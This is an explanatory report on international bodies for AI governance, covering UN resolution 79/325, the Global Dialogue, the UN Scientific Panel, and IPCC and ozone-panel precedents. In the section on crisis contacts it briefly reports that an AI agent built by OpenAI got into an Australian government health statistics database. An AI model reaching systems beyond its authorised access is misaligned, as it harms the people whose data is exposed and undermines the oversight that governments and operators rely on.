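# International bodies in AI governance: roles they can fill and functions they should avoid

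## What an international body is, and what could be asked of one for AI

An intergovernmental organisation is a standing body that states create and belong to. It has a mandate (the written statement of what it may and must do), a budget, and a secretariat (the permanent staff who run it between meetings of its members). Examples include the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Governments have started to build bodies of this kind for artificial intelligence, but they disagree about what these bodies should do. Proposals include a yearly conference, an agency with inspectors, a jointly run laboratory, and a fund that gives poorer countries computing power.

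The usual argument for acting internationally is that a country with excellent rules of its own may still suffer from another country's lax ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, pointed out that people use AI products across borders and that the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders too. Competition makes this worse, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason not to regulate. Another argument is fairness, since many countries cannot afford to build the technology and may get little from it unless somebody arranges access. These arguments support different kinds of organisation, because spreading a technology requires quite different powers from containing it.

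### Where the powers come from

A government can act on almost any subject, but an international organisation can act only on the subjects its member states have given it power over. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, called this the "principle of speciality" and applied it to the WHO in its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. Three years earlier, the WHO's assembly had asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break its legal obligations, in view of the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the judges found that none of them depends on whether a weapon is lawful, since the organisation would have to deal with the same injuries either way.

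An organisation may also use "implied" powers, which its founding text does not mention but which it needs to do its work. The extent of these powers is debatable. Judge Weeramantry, who dissented, thought the WHO's question was entirely within its proper concerns because the world would turn to the WHO for help after a nuclear attack. But a body whose members set it up to hold meetings cannot interpret its mandate as implying a power to inspect data centres.

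An intergovernmental body can have members other than states. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* allow for them, defining an international organisation as one that is established by a treaty or another instrument under international law and has its own legal personality. That could matter for AI, where private companies build most of the strongest systems. But a company has no obligations to an international body if it is not a member and its home government has passed no law on the subject.

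### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

States can put their agreements in several forms, and the form settles how much anyone has promised.

A treaty binds the states that join it. The UN's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four conditions for a treaty: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and it must be in writing. What the text is called hardly matters. When 29 countries signed the founding text of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it an agreement and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) called it a treaty, and both words can be right. It does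 matter whether a state has only signed, because many treaties bind a state only once it has ratified them, or formally consented, which in many countries follows a vote in parliament.

All 193 UN members have one vote each in the General Assembly. According to the UN's *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, they adopt most resolutions by consensus, after negotiating the text informally. Under Chapter IV of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss nearly anything and "make recommendations", but it may not legislate. The Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, stated that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to make rules that bind states in their dealings with one another.

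The Assembly does have authority over the UN's internal affairs, though. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly can also create subsidiary organs. A resolution can therefore set up a body and fund it, but it cannot make a state, let alone a company, give that body information.

Declarations are usually weaker still. States often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and taking on no legal duty, as they did in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. The Department of Justice Canada describes such texts as having "political or moral force". The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China, however, is a treaty despite its title. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began without binding force, but parts of it may since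 have become customary law, which grows out of what states regularly do and accept as obligatory. Parts of a voluntary text on AI could also become customary law, but nobody can plan when that would happen.

### Two lists of possible jobs

The two standard lists of what an AI body might do date from 2023. Ho and colleagues started from functions and identified eight. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (systems at or near the highest capability reached so far), and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting norms and standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs, namely models, data and compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres).

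They then grouped the eight into four hypothetical institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps check that they do. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them the compute and model access that safety work needs.

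Ho and colleagues saw problems with these proposals. They expected politics to influence the Commission's science and standards to lag behind the technology. The Collaborative might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, and the Safety Project might draw scarce safety researchers away from frontier AI companies. They also assessed each function by its purpose, giving monitoring and input control a plain "yes" only for managing rivalry between states and a "maybe" for making development safe.

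*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) starts instead from the existing literature. It collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by what the institution would do. The 49 include most of Ho and colleagues' designs, so the two lists can be compared.

| Model in Maas and Villalobos | What the body would do | An older example | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
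|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts know and where they disagree | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| 2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states to agree on a response | G7, OECD | No separate body; the Governance Organization sets norms |
| 3. Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and help states to apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
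| 4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspect, license, track or ban | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in its monitoring role |
| 5. Stabilisation and emergency response | Give early warning and coordinate in a crisis | Financial Stability Board | None |
| 6. International joint research | Run shared scientific projects | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
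| 7. Distribution of benefits and access | Share the technology or its proceeds | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Two of the most disputed jobs, allocating compute and deciding who leads research, have no row of their own. Compute appears under enforcement, as a resource to register and track, and under distribution, as a good to share. Ho and colleagues also mention it as a reward for countries that accept the rules. Deciding who leads research is part of joint research, because any shared laboratory needs a director and a programme, and somebody has to choose them. A government could therefore sign up to a mandate that sounds uncontroversial, such as "promote access" or "support joint research", and find later that it had handed over one of these decisions.

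Founding a new organisation is only one way to govern AI across borders. Maas and Villalobos counted four alternatives: a powerful country can pass laws that have effects abroad, or states can apply existing international law, adapt an existing organisation, or create an arrangement with no precedent. They warned that people who propose new institutions by analogy with decades-old ones tend to underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend what they already have.

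### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

The UN's next steps reflected that preference. In October 2023 the Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served as individuals. Its terms of reference included whether to create a new international agency, and it answered in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The members looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found a large gap in representation, with seven countries taking part in all of them and 118 in none. They made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills and capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat to coordinate the rest.

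They did not recommend an agency. They wrote that the case for one with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and they had met little appetite among governments for an expensive new organisation. Half of this reasoning is about what states would pay for in 2024, so it does not show that such an agency could not work. The members named developments that might reopen the question, among them the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control, systems in use that nobody can trace to an owner, and signs of "superintelligence". They also conceded that, because the technology moves so fast, a government that waits for the threat to appear may act too late.

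In the same month, September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. Its section on AI, *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, committed them to the panel and the dialogue, the first two items on the Advisory Body's list. The UN's timeline for negotiating the details, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists a first informal consultation in January 2025, a first draft in March and at least five readings by mid-May. According to its official record, the General Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

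The wording closely reflects the Assembly's legal powers. The Assembly can create its own organs, so it "establishes" the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts serve three-year terms, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, but only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to contribute. Military AI is outside the remit.

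Negotiation also made the plan smaller:

- The Advisory Body wanted a dialogue twice a year. The Assembly settled on one a year, for up to two days.
- The panel was to have issued quarterly digests and special reports on new risks as well as an annual survey. Its duty is now a single annual report, with thematic briefs as it sees fit.
- The Advisory Body had listed the voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents among the dialogue's purposes. The resolution leaves that out.
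- In place of a new AI office, the two bodies get secretariat support "within existing resources", plus whatever donors give.

The whole arrangement is also provisional. The Assembly may decide whether to continue it at a review of the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027.

The UN's two bodies share the field with several others. In one line each, the main ones are:

- The UN Scientific Panel assesses existing research for governments and does not prescribe policy.
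- The Global Dialogue brings governments and others together once a year; it first met in Geneva in July 2026.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, keeps a set of non-binding AI principles and tracks national policies.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, drew up a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which it opened for signature in 2024.
- The network of national AI safety institutes links government bodies that test and study advanced models, without a treaty behind it.
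- WAICO, with its seat in Shanghai, aims to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance.

Only the OECD, the Council of Europe and WAICO are intergovernmental organisations in the strict sense. The Panel and the Dialogue are offshoots of one, the UN, and the network is an arrangement among public agencies.

### Five questions to ask of any role

There is no agreed test of whether an international body can do a given job credibly. The five questions below are a working test written for this report. They have no legal standing and don't come from a published framework, but each concerns a difficulty that recurs in the sources above.

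1. Can the body get the information? A great deal of what matters about advanced AI sits inside a few companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it there. The Advisory Body listed this imbalance among its reasons for wanting a scientific panel. A body that depends on what companies choose to publish can still summarise research, but it cannot vouch for a model that it has never examined.

2. Do those who must act consent? This follows from the principle of speciality. If the job needs a state to open a facility or a company to stop a training run, then that state has to have agreed, and the company has to answer to a law that says so.

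3. Can it decide in time? Maas and Villalobos cite critics who point to the IAEA's slow growth. States founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, it took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only after the treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger powers of verification in 1997. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that a model at the frontier one year was outdated and widely available the next.

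4. Can a mistake be undone? An expert panel that misjudges a risk can correct itself in its next report. If a body releases a dangerous model to forty governments and somebody copies it, there is no getting it back.

5. Does the task need value judgements that only accountable governments should make? Experts can estimate how likely a harm is. How much of it to accept in return for growth, or which country's hospitals should come first, is not something that expertise settles. An intergovernmental body does have governments in it, so the members may be entitled to vote on such a matter where the secretariat or a scientific panel is not.

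These questions do not carry equal weight. A weak answer on timing may mean only that the body needs an emergency procedure, but a "no" on consent usually rules the proposal out, because good design cannot make an unwilling state cooperate.

The test also leans towards caution, because its questions cover only what could go wrong if the body acts, not what could happen if it doesn't. The Advisory Body raised this concern about waiting. One way to correct for it is to ask the same questions about whoever would do the job instead. If an international body would be slow and poorly informed about dangerous training runs, but the alternative is a company that judges its own, the body may still be the better choice.

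Civil aviation is a simple example. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, issues safety and security standards that experts from industry and government develop together. As the UN AI Advisory Body put it, these standards allow a plane from New York to land in Geneva without triggering a new safety audit.

Information is available, since ICAO and its member states both run safety audits. Consent is strong, partly because Ho and colleagues note that states close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification, so a government that ignores the standards cuts its own airlines off from those states. National regulators apply the rules at home, so ICAO does not have to give orders to any airline. Timing is manageable because the technology is well established. Although nobody can undo a crash, states can amend a poor standard, and its faults are likely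 to show up in particular accidents before they do harm everywhere. The value judgements are mild, since hardly anyone disputes that flights should be safe and that countries' aircraft should be able to use each other's airports.

Governments have kept control over which airlines may fly which routes, which determines who gets the money, and they mostly negotiate these rights in pairs. ICAO's success with safety standards is therefore no evidence that states would let it allocate routes.

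ICAO's success only partly carries over to AI. The Advisory Body called aviation an imperfect analogy because transport technology is settled and its civilian uses are easy to separate from its military ones. Neither is true of general-purpose AI. An AI agency with the same mandate as ICAO would have to write standards for systems that change while the standards are being drafted, and ask its members for technical details that some of them regard as military secrets.

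## Bringing governments together

Convening governments is the least demanding role an international body can fill. The body brings them together, sets the subject and records what they say, which requires no inspectors or power to give orders. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has completed one full cycle, so there is now a record to assess.

### From a resolution to two days in Geneva

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025 at an informal meeting in New York, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Five weeks later the President appointed two ambassadors to the UN as co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format", so the co-chairs had no treaty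 to draft. It is an informal space where governments, companies, researchers and civil society compare what they are doing.

From January 2026 the co-chairs ran consultations. Resolution 79/325 had given them seven themes, which appear on the consultation form that CCG and GNI (2026), two of the organisations that replied, filled in. The themes ranged from capacity-building (help with the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use and oversee AI) to open-source software and the compatibility of national rules. The co-chairs grouped them into four clusters:

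- AI's opportunities and its social, economic and cultural implications
- bridging the divides between countries that have AI and countries that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

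The UN also invited ministers and senior people from outside government to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. Some civil-society participants still found the preparations opaque. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes an event where they asked how the organisers chose the agenda and what inclusion would mean beyond symbolic presence.

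The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The UN Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report, each cluster had a plenary session, and another plenary brought governments and other participants together.

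Two days was short for a meeting of this size. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than eight hours. Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January against "two days of scripted national statements". Tanner and colleagues summarise the views of experts convened by the Brookings Institution later that month. Several saw the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the direction of AI governance, while others thought the discussion had stayed abstract.

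### A summary in place of a negotiated text

López and Tammsaar released an 18-page summary on 8 September. Governments did not agree to its wording, as they would with a negotiated text. When states negotiate, diplomats go through a draft line by line, and where they work by consensus, any one of them can delay or block a sentence. The final text contains only wording that no state was prepared to block, and other governments can later quote it to a state that accepted it.

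Co-chairs write a summary on their own responsibility and don't need any government's approval, so they can include an idea that a powerful delegation would have struck out of a negotiated text. But that delegation can also ignore the summary without breaking a commitment.

López and Tammsaar used this freedom cautiously. They reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

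- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not access alone.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights need attention throughout the life of an AI system, and so does protecting children in particular.
- Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and institutions, and the UN, with its universal membership, is well placed to host it.

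Opportunities, divides and human rights each had a cluster in Geneva, and each has an area of convergence in this list. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI also had a cluster, but it has no area of its own. Apart from harm to children, the list mentions safety only as risks to be weighed against opportunities. Most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first, yet it produced the least agreement worth reporting. That could mean that governments disagreed about safety, or only that they had more to say about capacity.

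The next session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects them to work towards common understandings on priorities, which is a harder task than their predecessors had.

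Oweke explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that both summaries will feed into consultations between governments on shared priorities, which will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, member states could have the Dialogue negotiate its conclusions, open talks on a legal instrument, or end the Dialogue.

### What a meeting is good for

Governments need a shared vocabulary before they can compare incidents or test results. Oweke credits the declaration that governments adopted at Bletchley Park in 2023 with giving them common terms for the risks of frontier AI. But Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, was still asking for a common definition of an "AI incident" when he briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported.

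Meetings also give officials someone to call in a crisis. On the day of Bengio's briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics. It is hard to know whether the Dialogue has created useful contacts for such a case. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions a narrow US-China agreement on AI incidents, but that belongs to a separate bilateral track.

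There is better evidence that large meetings help shape agendas. Child safety was a recurring theme in the Geneva summary, and France, Spain and the UN children's agency UNICEF formed a coalition on it at a recent dialogue without needing the agreement of 160 other delegations. A large meeting can be useful simply because a few willing countries find each other there.

The clearest gain is a voice for states without AI industries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares their interest in these negotiations to their efforts to move talks on tax and sovereign debt to the UN. In both fields, they found it painful to correct rules written without them, so they want to take part earlier with AI.

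International meetings can give countries a voice in AI governance, but not control over it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, as saying that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. A meeting cannot oblige a company to disclose what it knows, and its organisers cannot be sure that the right people will come. In June 2026 executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, at Évian in France. Three weeks later, a senior adviser from the White House science office represented the United States at working level in Geneva. Oweke complained to Stokel-Walker that companies calling on governments to band together had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN.

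### The summits, and the price of inviting everybody

Governments had already met at four AI summits, each organised independently by its host country, and the subject changed with the host. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 was about the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union committed to a network of AI safety institutes. The Paris summit in 2025 turned from safety to investment and adoption, with several funding pledges. India gave more room to the Global South at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and Oweke sees early signs that Switzerland will return to safety in 2027. Overall, he judges that the summits attracted attention and money but struggled to turn promises into lasting coordination.

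The Dialogue's themes, by contrast, come from a resolution, so no host can drop safety or capacity because it prefers another subject. It is also harder for a government to complain that it was not invited. In the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, Russia said that the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings left out most countries and could not serve as a basis for common rules. It welcomed the Dialogue, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia has its own reasons for disliking Western-led summits, but many poorer countries could also complain of being left out.

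A common worry about universal membership is that a text everybody can accept will contain very little. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the UN process, concedes that the inclusivity that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder, and that governments struggle to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". The four areas of convergence support this concern, since few governments would object to any of them and none would require a government to change a law.

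A smaller group of governments can write a stronger text. Before the General Assembly of September 2026, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that neither the United States nor China supported them. The signatories got their strong wording by doing without the two governments whose companies lead the field, so the disagreement that weakens a universal text remained unresolved. A small group doesn't guarantee an ambitious text either, as Paris showed.

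Universality therefore explains less of the weakness than it first seems to. It is most harmful when a deal needs only a few countries and the others can delay it. An agreement to test each other's models, for example, might need only the handful of states that have frontier developers. Including every country causes fewer problems when the subject is narrow enough for all of them to accept. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a rule of this kind to the Security Council in September 2026, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a rule would be worth having even if it covered only what every state could accept, although somebody would have to check that states kept to it.

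Nobody has to agree to a co-chairs' summary, so Williams and Cha could also get round the problem by using theirs to set out plainly where governments disagree and why. The Dialogue has barely done this, though it would tell readers more than another list of points nobody objects to.

### Guterres's call at Bridgetown

The government of Barbados and the UN held a one-day special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 people attended from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). He had already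 raised the idea at the General Assembly in September.

The framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support for countries that cannot manage these alone. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also reports a more modest version of the request, in which Guterres asked states to "begin discussions". They could do this within weeks, but finishing a framework with real oversight in a year would require them to agree on who may examine a company's models, and the governments that host those companies would have to consent.

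The timetable has other problems. The Dialogue cannot negotiate the framework under its present mandate, and Oweke estimates that the review that might change this mandate will start no earlier than October 2027. Any member state could propose a resolution in the General Assembly sooner. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, and in late November member states had yet to choose the successor who will inherit the deadline.

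Capacity was again a prominent topic, even at a summit on safety. The closing Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and capacity cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people from them. If Mottley is right, the governments that ranked capacity first in the Geneva consultations may have cared more about safety than their ranking suggests.

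Two speakers proposed setting conditions for AI companies, which would be more forceful than a call to action. Mottley wanted the power to cut off a foreign company's model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, before they get access to markets. States enforce aviation standards in roughly this way. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on such conditions alone, but countries that meet at a summit could agree to insist on them together, which would give the meeting some practical force without giving the UN new powers.

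### The American objection

The United States opposes most of this. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The General Assembly had created the Dialogue and the Panel without a vote four weeks earlier.

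According to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes tyrannical use of AI more likely. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stand in the way of progress. He wanted cooperation between sovereign nations instead of bureaucratic management, with an export programme through which allies could build their own AI systems on American technology.

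CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the executive order behind that programme aims at worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models along with the technology. So the US government does care what rules other countries follow, but it would rather those rules came with American technology than from a UN vote.

The American position has changed little since. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative, meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs instead of building every layer of the technology at home. In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump called plans for international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders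 call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A day later Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about losing control of AI did not justify constraining it with a new global governance structure, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The American government apparently accepts international dialogue, but Kratsios added that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

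The Dialogue's co-chairs cannot issue rules, and regulation stays with states, so "centralized control" is the wrong description of it. Many people who want the UN to do more accept this division of labour. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that governments should handle nationally whatever they can, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

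The warning about drift is harder to dismiss. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes for governments to negotiate, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Guterres wants independent oversight. Oweke speaks of a review that might give the UN bodies "more teeth". These proposals give American officials reason to think that some supporters see the meetings as a first step. But no resolution or treaty could bind the United States without its consent.

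Refusal also hurts Washington, because it leaves other governments to fill the gap. China told the Security Council in 2025 that it supported a central role for the UN in AI governance, and it has also promoted its own forum, WAICO. But China, like the United States, did not join the call for binding measures, so its support for the UN does not imply support for strict rules. Oweke thinks that any UN role beyond hosting blunt discussions depends on persuading the American government and its allies, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

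### The case for stopping at convening

*How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* (Nabil, 2025) argues that one can share some of the American doubts and still want the Dialogue to succeed. Ryan Nabil, who directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, addressed the paper to the diplomats who were then drafting the terms of the two UN bodies.

Nabil sees the UN as one of the few places where governments with very different views and resources can argue with each other, since most AI forums consist of neighbours or political allies. The UN cannot impose regulation, though, and national governments can fit rules to their own economies and political systems. If the UN tried to set binding rules, it would probably fail, and the failure would damage its standing as a neutral host. Nabil expects formal agreements to come from smaller groups of like-minded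 countries outside the UN.

In the meantime, Nabil suggested, the Dialogue could circulate templates for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which companies test products under adapted rules. Pairs of countries could also arrange joint sandboxes on the sidelines of its meetings. He also allowed for guidelines on narrow subjects where wide agreement was realistic. The resolution that followed in August 2025 came close to this design, creating a yearly exchange with no power to negotiate.

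The argument about credibility is persuasive, because a forum that promises oversight and delivers another statement will find it harder to get ministers to come back. The argument about enforcement is weaker. The UN cannot enforce AI rules today because states have not given it the powers to do so, but they could give such powers to it or to another body.

Nabil's preference for national regulation also works better for some countries than for others. Barbados, unlike the United States, cannot regulate OpenAI, and Australia had no say in how the company tested an agent that was in Australia's health statistics. Agreements among like-minded countries would help only if they included the governments that host the developers, and the most important of those governments does not currently want to be bound.

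## Producing a shared scientific assessment

Delegates at international meetings disagree partly about policy and partly about facts, and governments commission scientific assessments to narrow the disagreement about facts. Experts review existing research, report what it supports and where researchers still differ, and leave the decisions to governments. Several bodies already do this for AI, and much of the debate about them is over how closely governments should be involved.

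### How the IPCC turns research into an agreed text

Governments are heavily involved in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN's weather and environment agencies founded it in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Their representatives meet as a plenary and elect a bureau of scientists to run its work.

The assessment starts with scoping, in which experts, most of them nominated by governments, draft an outline for the plenary to approve. Governments therefore get answers to questions they asked, which gives them a reason to read the report. They can also use this stage to keep an awkward subject out of the outline.

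The bureau then selects the authors, mainly from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. It considers region and gender as well as expertise, which makes it harder for a country to dismiss the result as the work of other countries. But a researcher whose government dislikes her work depends on an observer organisation to nominate her.

Drafting and review take up much of the time needed to produce an IPCC report. Outside experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments comment on a second, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000 comments. Review catches errors and makes it harder for critics to complain that they weren't consulted, but it also means the authors have to stop admitting new research well before they publish.

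At the end of an IPCC assessment, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. The report's authors attend to check that each sentence still matches the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. Governments cannot easily disown a summary that their own delegates approved. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) credits this political commitment with carrying IPCC findings directly into national and international policy.

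The drawback of government approval is that politics influences the text. In 2014, charts that grouped countries' emissions by income stayed in the full IPCC report, but governments removed them from the summary. Pouget and colleagues also mention accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions of climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

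A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which is far too slow for AI. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued even at the slower rate, those tasks would become more than a thousand times longer in six years, and the assessment would describe systems that were no longer in use.

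The equivalent body for biodiversity, IPBES, uses a faster version of the same design. Its member governments also settle the scope and approve the summary, but usually in less detail, and it sets up working groups as it needs them. An assessment takes about three years, which is still a long time in AI.

### The ozone panels and the treaty behind them

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to have the evidence assessed at least every four years. Three panels do this, one for atmospheric science, one for effects on health and the environment, and one for technology and economics. Governments don't approve the reports line by line.

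The panels' advice had unusual force because the treaty has a clause on "adjustments", which lets the parties use the assessments to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party about six months later, and parliaments do not have to ratify them. In 1987 governments had agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for richer countries to 1996.

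The technology panel also advises on individual countries' requests to keep using a banned chemical, such as the pesticide methyl bromide on a particular crop. Its specialists check whether a substitute exists and recommend how much to allow, and the parties then decide. Many of the specialists have worked in the industries concerned, so they know whether a substitute works.

An AI panel could, like the Montreal Protocol's ozone panels, publish its reports without line-by-line approval by governments from the start, but it would not have the same influence, because there is no AI treaty with limits to adjust. The ozone panels also had better data, since the Protocol requires each party to report every year how much of each controlled chemical it produces, imports and exports. No comparable rule requires anyone to tell the UN which AI models companies are training or what those models did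 in tests.

### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The General Assembly wrote the UN Scientific Panel's mandate and appoints its members, and the panel's co-chairs answer questions there up to twice a year. But the panel has no plenary of governments, and no government approves its outlines, votes on its findings or has a right to comment on its drafts.

This choice was contested. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be protected from large technology companies. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role, because its agencies compete for mandates and donors.

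Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* counts more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Guterres said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed them, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. He then recommended 40 people. The UN General Assembly's rules allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, barred UN staff from serving, and gave governments' nominations "due consideration" but no guaranteed places. The 19 women and 21 men he recommended came from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

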